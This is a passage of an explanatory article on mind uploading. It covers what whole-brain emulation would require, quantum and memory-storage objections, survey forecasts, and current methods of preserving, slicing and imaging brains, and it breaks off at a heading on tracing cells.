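# Mind uploading: whether it is physically possible, when it could arrive, and how the law could protect uploaded people

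## What mind uploading is and what a digital person would be

Mind uploading is the hypothetical process of scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail to build a working copy of it on a computer. The copy, or upload, would have the person's memories and character, and would think, talk and make decisions as that person did. Nobody has uploaded a human, or even a mouse. Researchers have built basic models that cover nearly all the nerve cells of a worm or a fruit fly. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, described emulating a human brain as "likely a few decades away".

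An upload would be a digital person, someone who exists as a running computer program. Such a person would need a computer much as other people need a body, but somebody else would probably control the computer.

### What there is to copy

A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons. A typical neuron has many short branches, called dendrites, that bring signals in, and one long branch, the axon, that carries signals out. When enough input arrives within a short time, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon. An axon meets another cell at a synapse. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. One neuron can have thousands of synapses, which differ in strength. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that shaped most later work, puts the number of synaptic strengths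 in a human brain at a hundred trillion or more.

A connectome is a complete map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses. It leaves out much of what matters, including how readily each neuron fires and the neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons behave at once.

The brain's wiring also keeps changing. Some synapses strengthen with repeated use, others weaken, and new ones grow while old ones disappear. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and it is how a brain learns and remembers. A scan would capture a person's brain at one moment. For the copy to go on living as that person, it would need the rules by which the brain changes as well as the state it was in. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes that state in finer detail, including ion concentrations,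 the density of receptors, and the pattern of chemical tags on proteins. How much of this detail a copy would need is an open question.

### Copying the behaviour or copying its causes

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, two words that people often treat as synonyms. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing what causes them inside. An emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces the same internal causes and effects, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary, which picks up the diarist's style and opinions and may fool their friends. If asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory,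 or report that there was none.

A diary contains far too little information to specify its writer's brain, and even a much bigger diary would not contain enough. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a recording of everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime would come to under 2 × 10^14 bits. That is at most two bits per synapse, and those bits would also have to specify which cells each synapse joins.

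Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation in symbols. They treat a brain as having a state x(t) that changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and an output that depends on that state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and a closely matching starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F = f as well, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

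No model of a brain is likely to meet the strict version. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference can grow until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own random noise. That seems the right standard for an upload, which need only do something the original might have done.

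### Why a human brain model is not yet a person

A whole-brain emulation is a model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes. The 2025 report sets a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation", so that the term isn't applied to every model with neurons. The middle column below lists the five requirements from the web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The right column gives the stricter working definition that Schons, the physician who led the project, uses in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025).

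| | Minimal brain emulation | Biologically faithful emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons covered | Approximately all | All |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Verified wiring diagram |
| Cell types | Diverse | Diverse, including cells other than neurons |
| Model of each neuron | At least a point neuron (a unit with no shape that adds up its inputs and fires) | Several compartments per neuron |
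| Timing | Fine enough to follow spikes | Milliseconds |
| Plasticity | No requirement | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulators | No requirement | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | No requirement | Virtual body |

The minimal standard is low for anyone hoping to survive through uploading. In the web edition, a model counts as "whole brain" if it includes 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the volume (the threshold is 90 percent of neurons in the long edition), so a human model could leave out about four billion neurons and still qualify. A model could also meet all five requirements and be unable to form a lasting memory, because plasticity is not one of them. Zanichelli and colleagues state that meeting the standard only makes a model a candidate, and that how closely it matches a real brain is measured separately.

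Even a very good model of a human brain might not reproduce any particular person. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success, a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do. At a separate level, an "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. If the brain came from a pet, the owner should be able to recognise the animal. Only an individual emulation is an upload. Three higher levels cover filling the person's social role, having conscious experience, and being the same person, but Sandberg and Bostrom left these out of their analysis as too poorly understood.

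The first digital human brains will probably be generic. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects early human models to be "generic, rather than personality-preserving", because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons using an MRI scan of one team member's brain. That model may look personal, but MRI cannot show single cells, so the team extrapolated the wiring, and the data did not include that person's memories.

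### Where the idea came from

In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells one at a time with synthetic parts, without a break in consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's computer stores its citizens' minds between lives. By the 1980s philosophers were using brain copying as a thought experiment about identity, with little interest in whether anyone could do it.

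In a 1989 technical report, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle worked through what it would take to slice a brain, image it with electron microscopes and trace the cells with software. Sandberg and Bostrom regard the report as the first careful analysis. Merkle thought a full map of something as large as a human brain was only a few decades away. That was optimistic, since by 2025 the largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses was about one cubic millimetre. Around the time of Merkle's report, the roboticist Hans Moravec brought uploading to a wide readership in *Mind Children*, and in 1994 the economist Robin Hanson published the first study of how copyable minds would affect an economy.

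The 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, was meant to turn speculation into an engineering problem with assumptions that experiments could refute. One of those assumptions is that people could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as long as they had a full inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours. That assumption explains much of uploading's appeal. No one has properly tested it, but if it is right, uploading could arrive before a theory of the mind does.

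Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which works out the economics of a world where emulated people, or "ems", do most of the jobs. An em in his sense is always a copy of somebody. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that the idea is to port the software in a specific human brain to new hardware. *The Age of Em* takes the technology as given and, according to *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017), applies present-day social science to what follows.

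### Karnofsky's digital people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did much to popularize the term "digital people" through a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes. The main one is *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* (2021). In a companion piece, the *Digital People FAQ*, he asks readers to imagine a computer simulation of a specific person in a virtual environment, reacting to virtual hunger, virtual weather and a virtual inbox just as that person would.

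Karnofsky's analogy is a 1997 video game in which the football player Jerry Rice appears as a crude figure who runs and catches roughly as Rice did. Karnofsky imagines the designers improving the figure until it gives interviews, jokes with its virtual children and files its virtual taxes exactly as Rice would, and says that it would then have a mind that works like Rice's. The analogy blurs the diary example's distinction between simulation and emulation, because game designers improve outputs, and better outputs alone do not turn a simulation into an emulation. When Karnofsky discusses feasibility, he relies on scanning and copying real brains, which is the sounder basis.

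He also counts more than uploads as digital people. He uses the term for any digital being that has moral value and human rights and can deal with its surroundings at least as skilfully as people do now. Uploads are the easiest kind to imagine. He thinks it reasonably likely that digital people will differ a good deal from today's humans by the time they are possible, or soon after.

In Karnofsky's account, three properties make digital people important, and the first is that they can be copied. *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes a worker with a report due who orders a temporary copy of himself, then wakes up in a hotel room and discovers that he is the copy. If he finishes his half of the report, he can retire to a community where people run slowly and cheaply. Copying could also settle questions that social science rarely can, because one person could try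 two careers or two cities and compare the results.

Digital people could also run much faster than biological ones. He expects extraordinary economic growth because the workforce would both multiply and speed up. Of the three, speed depends most on hardware. Even though it was simplified, the Fudan model ran 120 times slower than a real brain.

The last is control over surroundings. In one of the sketches, a woman named Alice goes digital and wakes on a mountainside, a few inches taller and without her chronic back pain. Karnofsky notes that changing her personality would be much harder, since engineers might be able to run a brain without knowing how to alter it. On Cold Takes, he writes that digital people would experience whatever world they wanted, or whatever world the controller of their environment wanted. His warnings about abuse come from the second possibility.

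Karnofsky believes that detailed enough copies would be conscious. Most of the predicted effects on productivity and social science do not depend on this, but consciousness does determine whether Alice's relief from pain is good for anybody.

### From a brain to a running person

Hanson's process for making an em, as Gizmodo reported it, has three steps, and Karnofsky's has four. Dividing the process into more steps makes it easier to see where a person could be harmed.

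1. Preserve the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals to halt decay. If the chemicals arrive late, the structures that held a memory may already be gone.
2. Scan it. Machines cut the brain into ultrathin slices and image each one. The biological person does not survive this, and a ruined slice has no replacement.
3. Reconstruct the wiring. Software traces every neuron from image to image. When it splits one cell in two, or merges two cells into one, the copy loses connections the person had or gains some they never had.
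4. Model the cells. Researchers give each neuron and synapse equations and fill in the numbers. Numbers borrowed from other people's brains could pull the copy's character towards theirs.
5. Run the model. A host, meaning whoever controls the computers, starts the program. The same host can pause it, duplicate it or delete it.
6. Supply a body and surroundings. Programmers feed in sights, sounds and bodily signals and turn the brain's output into speech and movement. A fault here could leave someone blind, in pain or unable to tell anyone.

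Karnofsky guesses that the hardest part is learning which details of the brain matter and how to observe them, and that computing power is a lesser obstacle. Damage during preservation or scanning is permanent because the tissue is gone, but researchers who still have the scan can correct a faulty model and start again. They will often discover the fault only by running the model, though, and if the copy can feel anything, it will experience the failed attempt. The 2008 roadmap puts mice and then larger mammals before humans, partly to learn how well memory and individuality survive the process and partly to investigate safety.

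## Does physics allow it, and how much of the brain must be copied?

There is a good argument that uploading is possible in principle. A brain is a finite physical object and, as far as anyone knows, a computer can calculate what such an object will do, apart from genuine randomness. Heat also constantly jostles every molecule in a working brain. Whatever makes someone the person they are must survive that jostling, so a copy should not need every molecule in its exact place. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that he knows of no current reason to think digital people impossible. However, the point about jostling proves less than it seems to.

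The claim about computers is a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can compute anything a physical process can. Sandberg and Bostrom build on the thesis but note that it does not make the calculation practical. Noise largely answers the common objection that voltages in the brain vary smoothly while a computer stores numbers in steps. In recordings of the electrical field around neurons, the signal is on the order of millivolts and the background noise is tens of microvolts, a ratio of roughly a hundred. Seven binary digits can represent 128 levels, so a computer can easily store the signal as finely as the noise allows.

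The brain's tolerance of noise is weaker evidence that a simplified copy would work. Small events do sometimes affect behaviour, since stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. More importantly, random errors tend to cancel out, but a model that leaves out a whole class of molecule, or makes every synapse slightly too strong, repeats the same error everywhere and all the time. Tolerance of noise therefore means that engineers can ignore the exact positions of molecules, but it does not show that they can leave out any particular kind of molecule.

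Uploading needs scale separation, meaning a level of detail below which fine events affect larger ones only in ways that a simple rule can summarize. A computer has such a level, because a program can emulate its logic without modelling the currents in its chips, but a turbulent fluid does not. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no such level. The brain probably has at least one, because cells replace most of their proteins within weeks, and it is hard to see how a memory could last fifty years if it depended on the fate of each molecule.

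### Behaving like a person and predicting one

An upload has to behave as the person would, which is much easier than predicting everything the person will do. Suppose a woman is torn over a job offer. Her upload might accept while she declines because random noise tipped the two decisions differently, and that wouldn't make it a worse copy. But if she has never drunk alcohol and her upload asks for whisky every night, the copying went wrong.

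An intermediate standard is to correctly predict the probabilities of all a person's choices. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether a machine could do this after scanning the person's brain without harming it, as physicists can for the decay of a radioactive atom. A perfectly faithful upload would make this possible, since one could run a thousand copies and count their answers. A physical barrier to such prediction would therefore also limit how faithful an upload could be.

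### Quantum objections

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states. Contact with the surroundings quickly destroys the superposition, a process called decoherence. If brains used superpositions to think, a model built from ordinary neurons would leave out part of how they think.

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff believe that the brain uses quantum effects. Their theory, Orch OR, places this quantum activity in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. *Time-Irreversible Quantum-Classical Dynamics of Molecular Models in the Brain* (2025) summarizes the theory as saying that gravity makes quantum superpositions in the tubes unstable, that they collapse by themselves, and that the tubes process information "in a non-computational way". The last claim is the most damaging to uploading,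 because if it is right, no computer could reproduce what the tubes do. A quantum computer would not help, because it can solve some problems faster but cannot solve uncomputable ones.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long such superpositions could last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and resting would have all those ions both inside and outside the cell, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. A single collision between one of the ions and a passing particle is enough to reveal that ion's position and end the superposition. If N ions each collide at a rate Λ, the superposition lasts about 1/(NΛ). This gives about 10^-14 seconds for a single ion and about 10^-20 seconds for a million. For microtubules, Tegmark considered a travelling pulse of electric charge, disturbed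 by the nearest ion outside the tube.

| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a firing and a resting neuron | 10^-20 to 10^-19 |
| Superposition of a pulse in a microtubule | 10^-13 |
| Pulse travelling along a short microtubule | 5 × 10^-7 |
| Neuron firing | 10^-4 to 10^-3 |
| Thought, speech and movement | 10^-2 to 1 |

Hameroff and two colleagues replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that corrected figures give coherence times as long as their theory needs. *Quantum Models of Mind* then reported that the reply was mistaken about the temperatures at which the calculation applies. In *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025) argue that coherence could last about a millionth of a second if the inside of the tube acts as a well-shielded cavity, and they propose experiments to check.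 *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) gives an estimate of 10^-15 to 10^-13 seconds, which is no more favorable to the theory than Tegmark's. Even a millionth of a second would be only a hundredth to a thousandth of the time a neuron takes to fire.

Decoherence does not count against every quantum theory of mind. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark that shares his paper's title, defends a theory that does not rely on long-lived superpositions. But nobody has found a mental ability that needs a quantum explanation, and it seems reasonable to plan without one. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that if microtubules did turn out to be ordinary quantum computers, an emulation would need a hundred billion linked machines with 130,000 quantum bits each.

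Aaronson's objection is subtler, and Tegmark's calculation does not answer it. Aaronson starts from the no-cloning theorem, which says that no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. A quantum bit has the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Two copies of it would contain terms such as α² and αβ, but quantum processes are linear, so they cannot produce squares or products of α and β. Measuring the quantum bit does not help either, because a measurement yields one ordinary bit and destroys the rest of the information.

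Aaronson then imagines that some of a person's choices depend on "freebits", quantum states left over from the early universe for which nobody could work out the odds. One photon might nudge a few molecules beside a sodium channel, which might then open and make the neuron fire. For this to matter, the effect would have to influence a decision within about ten seconds, rather than a year, and leave no other traces from which a machine could predict it. Aaronson is sceptical of this picture himself. He thinks the answer depends on whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", a set of large-scale features that hold everything relevant to memory and thought, behave like an ordinary computation, and are affected by quantum events only through random noise. He says it is an open scientific question whether the brain has such a layer.

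If there is no such layer, Aaronson warns, a copy could miss much of what matters to thought. It would probably lose less of its memory and character, because these last for decades and a state that the warm brain disrupts almost at once is poorly suited to storing them. In Aaronson's account, freebits need not explain how the brain is organized. A copy without freebits would plausibly remember the same childhood and use ordinary random numbers to make its close decisions. Some people would say that it had lost its free will, but its friends would find it hard to notice a difference.

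### Eleven levels of detail

If an upload doesn't need quantum states, the practical question is how much detail the copy must include. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at their 2007 workshop. Each level from the fourth to the tenth includes everything in the previous level and adds more. Their 2008 estimates assume a human brain running in real time. FLOP/s means arithmetic operations per second.

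| Level | What the model contains | Storage (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mental functions, as in classic AI | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | Unknown |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Single neurons, their spikes and their synapses | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 10^22 |
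| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules, including transmitters | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8 | How proteins are joined into complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions within and between molecules | Unknown | Unknown |

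Simulating the brain at the most detailed level would take enormous computers but little insight, because the mechanics of molecules is well understood. The least detailed level would need very little computing but would require knowing how thought works. Levels 2 and 3 are too coarse for an upload. Level 2 maps the brain's regions, and that map is much the same in everyone, while level 3 averages over groups of neurons and so loses the individual synapses. Level 4 is the first that could capture one person's wiring.

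When Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the workshop in 2007, the consensus was that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute uses an estimate centred near level 5, but that figure comes from the same workshop, so it adds no independent support. The poll is thin evidence for choosing a level, and the choice matters because going from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the computing by ten million.

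### A rough information budget

Storing a level 4 copy is the easier part. This estimate assumes 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, which is the low end for synapses. Identifying which of the 86 billion cells a synapse leads to takes 37 binary digits, or five bytes after rounding up. (Sandberg and Bostrom allow four bytes, which can number only about 4.3 billion cells.) They allow four more bytes for the synapse's strength and recent activity. At nine bytes each, 100 trillion synapses take up 900 terabytes. A generous thousand bytes for each neuron adds 86 terabytes, for a total of about one petabyte. A few dozen of today's largest hard drives could hold it.

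Sandberg and Bostrom's figure is eight times higher mainly because they assume ten times as many connections. Scaling their other levels of detail to 100 trillion synapses gives roughly 100 petabytes for small molecules and 1,000 petabytes for proteins. Big data centres could store that much. The raw images from a scan would be larger still. Collecting the data is harder than storing it, since nobody can yet measure a hundred kinds of molecule at every synapse of one brain.

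### What survives when the brain goes quiet

Uploading from a preserved brain also assumes that memories are stored in the brain's lasting structure, rather than in activity that stops at death. The best human evidence for this comes from surgery. To repair the aorta, the body's largest artery, surgeons sometimes cool a patient to around 20°C, so that the brain needs less oxygen, and then stop the circulation. The brain's electrical activity fades in the cold. *Neurocognitive Monitoring and Care During Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Bypass* describes how it resumes when the blood flows again and the brain warms up.

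EEG recordings, which pick up electrical activity through the scalp, only partly support the common claim that these operations prove a brain can switch off completely and come back. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, followed 36 patients whose lowest temperature averaged 19.7°C and got usable recordings from nine. While circulation was stopped, six of the nine recordings were flat and three showed slow waves. According to *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection*, 75 to 88 percent of patients still have some electrical activity at 20°C, and in one study it stopped in more than 95 percent of patients only at 12.7°C. Even a flat recording from a strip of electrodes on the forehead cannot prove that every neuron has stopped.

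Recovery is good but not perfect. *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs* (Percy, Widman and colleagues) reports that 29 patients fully kept their abilities, based on interviews with them and people who knew them. Interviews can miss small losses. CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* summarizes a comparison of 29 deep-cooled patients with 33 who had surgery without the procedure. Eleven people in one group and 13 in the other had cognitive problems afterwards, including some memory decline, which suggests that the surgery caused the problems rather than the cooling. The American College of Cardiology's *Cognitive Effects During Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* (2023) describes a trial in which patients had less grey matter and weaker connections between some brain regions after circulatory arrest, whatever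 the temperature.

Still, memories that depended on continuous firing should not survive a long pause in brain activity, yet patients wake up remembering their past. An upload would probably lose only what the person was thinking at the end and perhaps memories from shortly before the scan. But a cold brain keeps both its molecules and its wiring, so we can't tell from the surgery which of the two holds the memories. One finding counts against the simplest version of the wiring theory. In the cold, the tiny spines on which many synapses sit disappear from some neurons, then grow back in the same places on rewarming, so something other than the spines must mark where they belong.

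### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*. Between August and October 2024, they emailed researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, and people listed in the booklets of a computational neuroscience conference. They received 33 responses from the memory experts (12.1 percent of working addresses) and 279 from the conference group (7.3 percent). Of these 312 people, 230 finished the survey.

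Of the respondents, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". The wording may have raised that figure, because the question opened by attributing the view to other neuroscientists and citing a paper. A smaller share, 45.6 percent, agreed that a perfect static snapshot of a brain, molecules included, would be enough to read out at least one specific memory, and 32.1 percent disagreed. This second claim matters more to uploading. When asked what else might be needed, 46.5 percent chose recordings of changing activity and 5.2 percent chose quantum properties. Most also thought that reading out a memory would require measuring at least some individual biomolecules. This is compatible with the view that memory lies mainly in connections and synaptic strengths, since a synapse's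 strength depends partly on the molecules in it.

The survey then described an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions, fixed with chemicals and stored at very low temperature. The median respondent gave a 41 percent chance that it would hold enough information to decode some long-term memories, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent, and few were near the median. For an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories, the median was 40 percent if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 percent if they had recorded the same animal's cells beforehand. Memory experts were less hopeful than the conference group about decoding memories (30 against 50 percent), but the gap could be due to chance.

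Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of a species. The medians were:

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a worm) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for humans are less precise than they look, because after 2095 the form offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". Few people replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Kendziorra works for a foundation devoted to biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of later revival, although the invitation email did not reveal what the questions would be. The survey gives a fair picture of how divided the field is but is poor evidence of who is right.

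### The case for copying more

A good deal of biology beyond wiring and synaptic strength could matter. *What is memory?*, a 2016 collection of views by memory researchers, calls the mechanism of memory "one of the great unsolved problems of biology". *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reviewed 70 years of work and found that most studies supported a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence was still missing. Memories might also be stored in lasting changes to a neuron's ion channels, which set how easily it fires, or in chemical tags that turn genes up or down. If memories depend on these, a map of the wiring would miss them, and the scan would have to record molecules inside cells.

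Glia, the brain's other main family of cells, are a second worry. They insulate axons, pass waves of calcium to one another, and can excite or quiet nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that emulating them in the same detail as neurons would require at least ten times as much storage. Computing needs would grow less, because glial signals take seconds rather than milliseconds.

An upload would almost certainly need to include neuromodulators, since they affect mood, learning and consciousness. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators and expected more to be found. Many drift through the fluid between cells, and simulations suggest that a single release of dopamine can be detected up to 20 micrometres away, far beyond the synapse it came from.

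Even if the model of an uploaded brain must include all of this, the scan may not have to capture it all. If dopamine acts on a given type of cell in much the same way in everyone, researchers can learn the rule from other brains and apply it to the one they are copying. They would need to measure in the person's own brain only the details that differ between people and cannot be worked out from the visible structure. Glia and neuromodulators may mostly work the same way in everyone, but molecular changes that store a particular memory would differ from person to person, which makes them the more serious obstacle to uploading.

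Zanichelli and colleagues call it "a strictly empirical question" which details are necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest answering it by building the most detailed model possible and then simplifying it until its behaviour changes. Zanichelli and colleagues would begin with worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, whose brains are small enough for researchers to measure structure, activity and molecules in the same animal.

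## Preserving and scanning a human brain

Laboratories already preserve, scan and trace pieces of brain about the size of a grain of sand. Nobody has yet shown that a whole human brain can be preserved well enough to scan and trace.

### Fixing the tissue

Brain cells start to break down within minutes of losing their blood supply. Neuroscientists stop the damage by pumping aldehydes, such as formaldehyde, through the blood vessels. Aldehydes bind proteins together, which locks the brain's structure in place. But fixation alone won't reliably preserve a brain for a century, and a human brain might not be scanned for a long time. Cold slows decay further, but if ice forms, its crystals tear cells apart. Cryonics organizations, which store people after death in the hope of reviving them, therefore fill the brain with cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, and cool it until it sets like glass.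 The cryoprotectant draws water out of the brain, which shrinks the tissue and makes it hard to see where one cell ends and the next begins.

Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, a method from 2015, combines chemical fixation with cryopreservation. The aldehydes go in first and hold everything in place while the cryoprotectant seeps in slowly. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026), by the founder of the preservation start-up Nectome, describes how the method won a $100,000 prize. To win, a contestant had to preserve the connectome of a whole large mammal brain in a form that allowed what the Brain Preservation Foundation called "extremely long-term storage", meaning more than a hundred years. Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist who started the foundation, spent three days watching Nectome's founder preserve a rabbit and a pig. Hayworth put tamper-proof stickers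 on the samples whenever he left them, and did the final cutting and imaging himself. He and another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, then traced neurons through samples from randomly chosen regions and awarded the prize.

This is strong evidence that the method works on a large brain under ideal conditions, although random samples could miss a small region that the fixative never reached. A bigger problem is that the animals were unconscious but still alive when the pumps took over from their hearts, so circulation to their brains never stopped. The law does not allow this with a person, even one who is dying and asks for it, so preservation has to wait until after legal death.

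The founder spent nine years adapting the method to that delay. The new version includes a blood thinner and faster surgery. According to the abstract of Nectome's 2026 preprint, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, a team has about 14 minutes after the heart stops to start washing out the blood. The founder works to a limit of 12 minutes. In the pig experiments, as Future Timeline (2026) describes them, the team flushed out the blood, then pumped in fixative, then cryoprotectant. In one pig, the surgery took four and a half minutes and the brain appears traceable. In a comparison of two other samples, a delay of a few minutes left large empty patches in the tissue.

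Results in humans are much worse. The founder's best result came from a 46-year-old man with the nerve disease ALS, who had an assisted death and donated his body to research. Preservation began about 90 minutes after he died. Some regions received no fluid, and Hayworth did not think the cells were traceable in images from a region that did. The founder had once hoped for a two-hour window, which would have let hospices offer preservation after a natural death. A twelve-minute window requires a team standing by at a planned death. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) reported in May that Nectome was preparing to offer the procedure to terminally ill people. No public evidence by then showed a traceable whole human brain, and dying people may well have worse blood vessels than laboratory pigs.

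Other researchers leave out the fixative. Cryonicists like this approach because unfixed tissue might conceivably work again one day, while fixed tissue would need extraordinary repairs first. The cryobiologist Greg Fahy discussed his 2026 paper on it on The Alcor Podcast. A review of the paper, *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, reports that synapses looked good after the team removed most of the cryoprotectant, but that some neurons had "exploded", apparently because the team removed it too quickly. Fahy's team says it has solved this problem, but hasn't yet published the work. The only human evidence comes from a 73-year-old cancer patient whose brain was already badly short of oxygen before preservation began. His cells regained their general shapes when the team partly rehydrated them. As the review also notes, nobody has shown that the wiring is traceable in brains preserved this way, so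 fixation is the better choice for anyone hoping to be uploaded.

### Keeping it until the scan

Fixed tissue is fairly easy to store. In a demonstration for a potential funder, Nectome kept half of a rat's brain at −32°C and the other half in an oven at 60°C. After twelve hours, randomly chosen slices from both halves looked nearly identical under an electron microscope. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* describes a protocol that needs only laboratory freezers, and its developers expect the tissue to keep its structure even if a freezer fails. In its preprint, Nectome says it expects brains to remain stable for thousands of years. The oven test doesn't prove this, because the company's founder equates twelve hours at 60°C to about a week at room temperature.

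It also matters whether the brain's molecules survive, because an upload may need more than the wiring. In *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough*, Nectome estimates that one synapse it photographed originally contained about two million proteins, and that almost all are probably still there. The photograph is too coarse to show individual proteins, so it can't confirm this. Even a protein that survives fixation can be hard to identify afterwards.

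### Slicing or swelling

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and the gap between two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Tracing the wiring therefore requires voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 to 20 nanometres across. Ordinary light microscopes blur together objects closer than roughly 250 nanometres sideways or 550 nanometres in depth.

Electron microscopes show far finer detail, but only in very thin layers. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out, then cut it into slices typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Cut into 30-nanometre slices, a human brain would cover four hectares. Other machines photograph the surface of a block, shave off that layer, which destroys it, and then photograph the next. The fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once. They can reach 3.6 billion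 voxels per second in bursts but, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, average only 100 to 200 million when sample changes and downtime are included.

Expansion microscopy reveals finer detail by enlarging the tissue instead of using a sharper microscope. Technicians soak the tissue in chemicals that form a gel, attach its molecules to the gel, and add water. The gel swells evenly and moves the molecules apart. A version called LICONN expands mouse brain tissue about 16-fold in each direction. In theory, this lets an ordinary light microscope distinguish details 16 nanometres apart sideways and 34 in depth. LICONN achieves about 20 and 50. Volume grows by 16 cubed, or 4,096 times, so a human brain of 1.2 litres would become nearly five cubic metres of gel.

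| | Electron microscopy with 91 beams | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Under 10 nm sideways; slice thickness limits depth | About 20 nm sideways, 50 nm in depth |
| Average speed, voxels per second | 100 to 200 million | 17 million |
| Molecular information | Very little | Chosen proteins, which antibodies mark with dye |
| Equipment | Scarce machines costing millions of dollars | A standard light microscope |

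Expansion microscopy looks more promising for uploading than electron microscopy, though it is currently slower. An electron microscope shows a synapse's shape but not which receptors it has. With LICONN, researchers can label proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, and can also find gap junctions, the direct electrical connections that electron microscopes often miss. Using a related method, researchers have mapped more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain by staining and imaging it repeatedly. Each round adds time, and nobody knows how many proteins would have to be mapped for an upload. The evidence that neurons can be traced in brains preserved by Nectome also comes from electron microscopes, so researchers would have to check that these brains swell evenly and still take up the dyes.

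X-ray microscopes can image much thicker pieces of tissue, which would avoid most of the slicing. One team has resolved individual synapses with X-rays, but it needed a synchrotron (a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays), very low temperatures and a radiation-resistant resin. Synchrotron time is scarce, and imaging a whole mammal's brain this way would need much better detectors.

### Tracing the cells and correcting the errors

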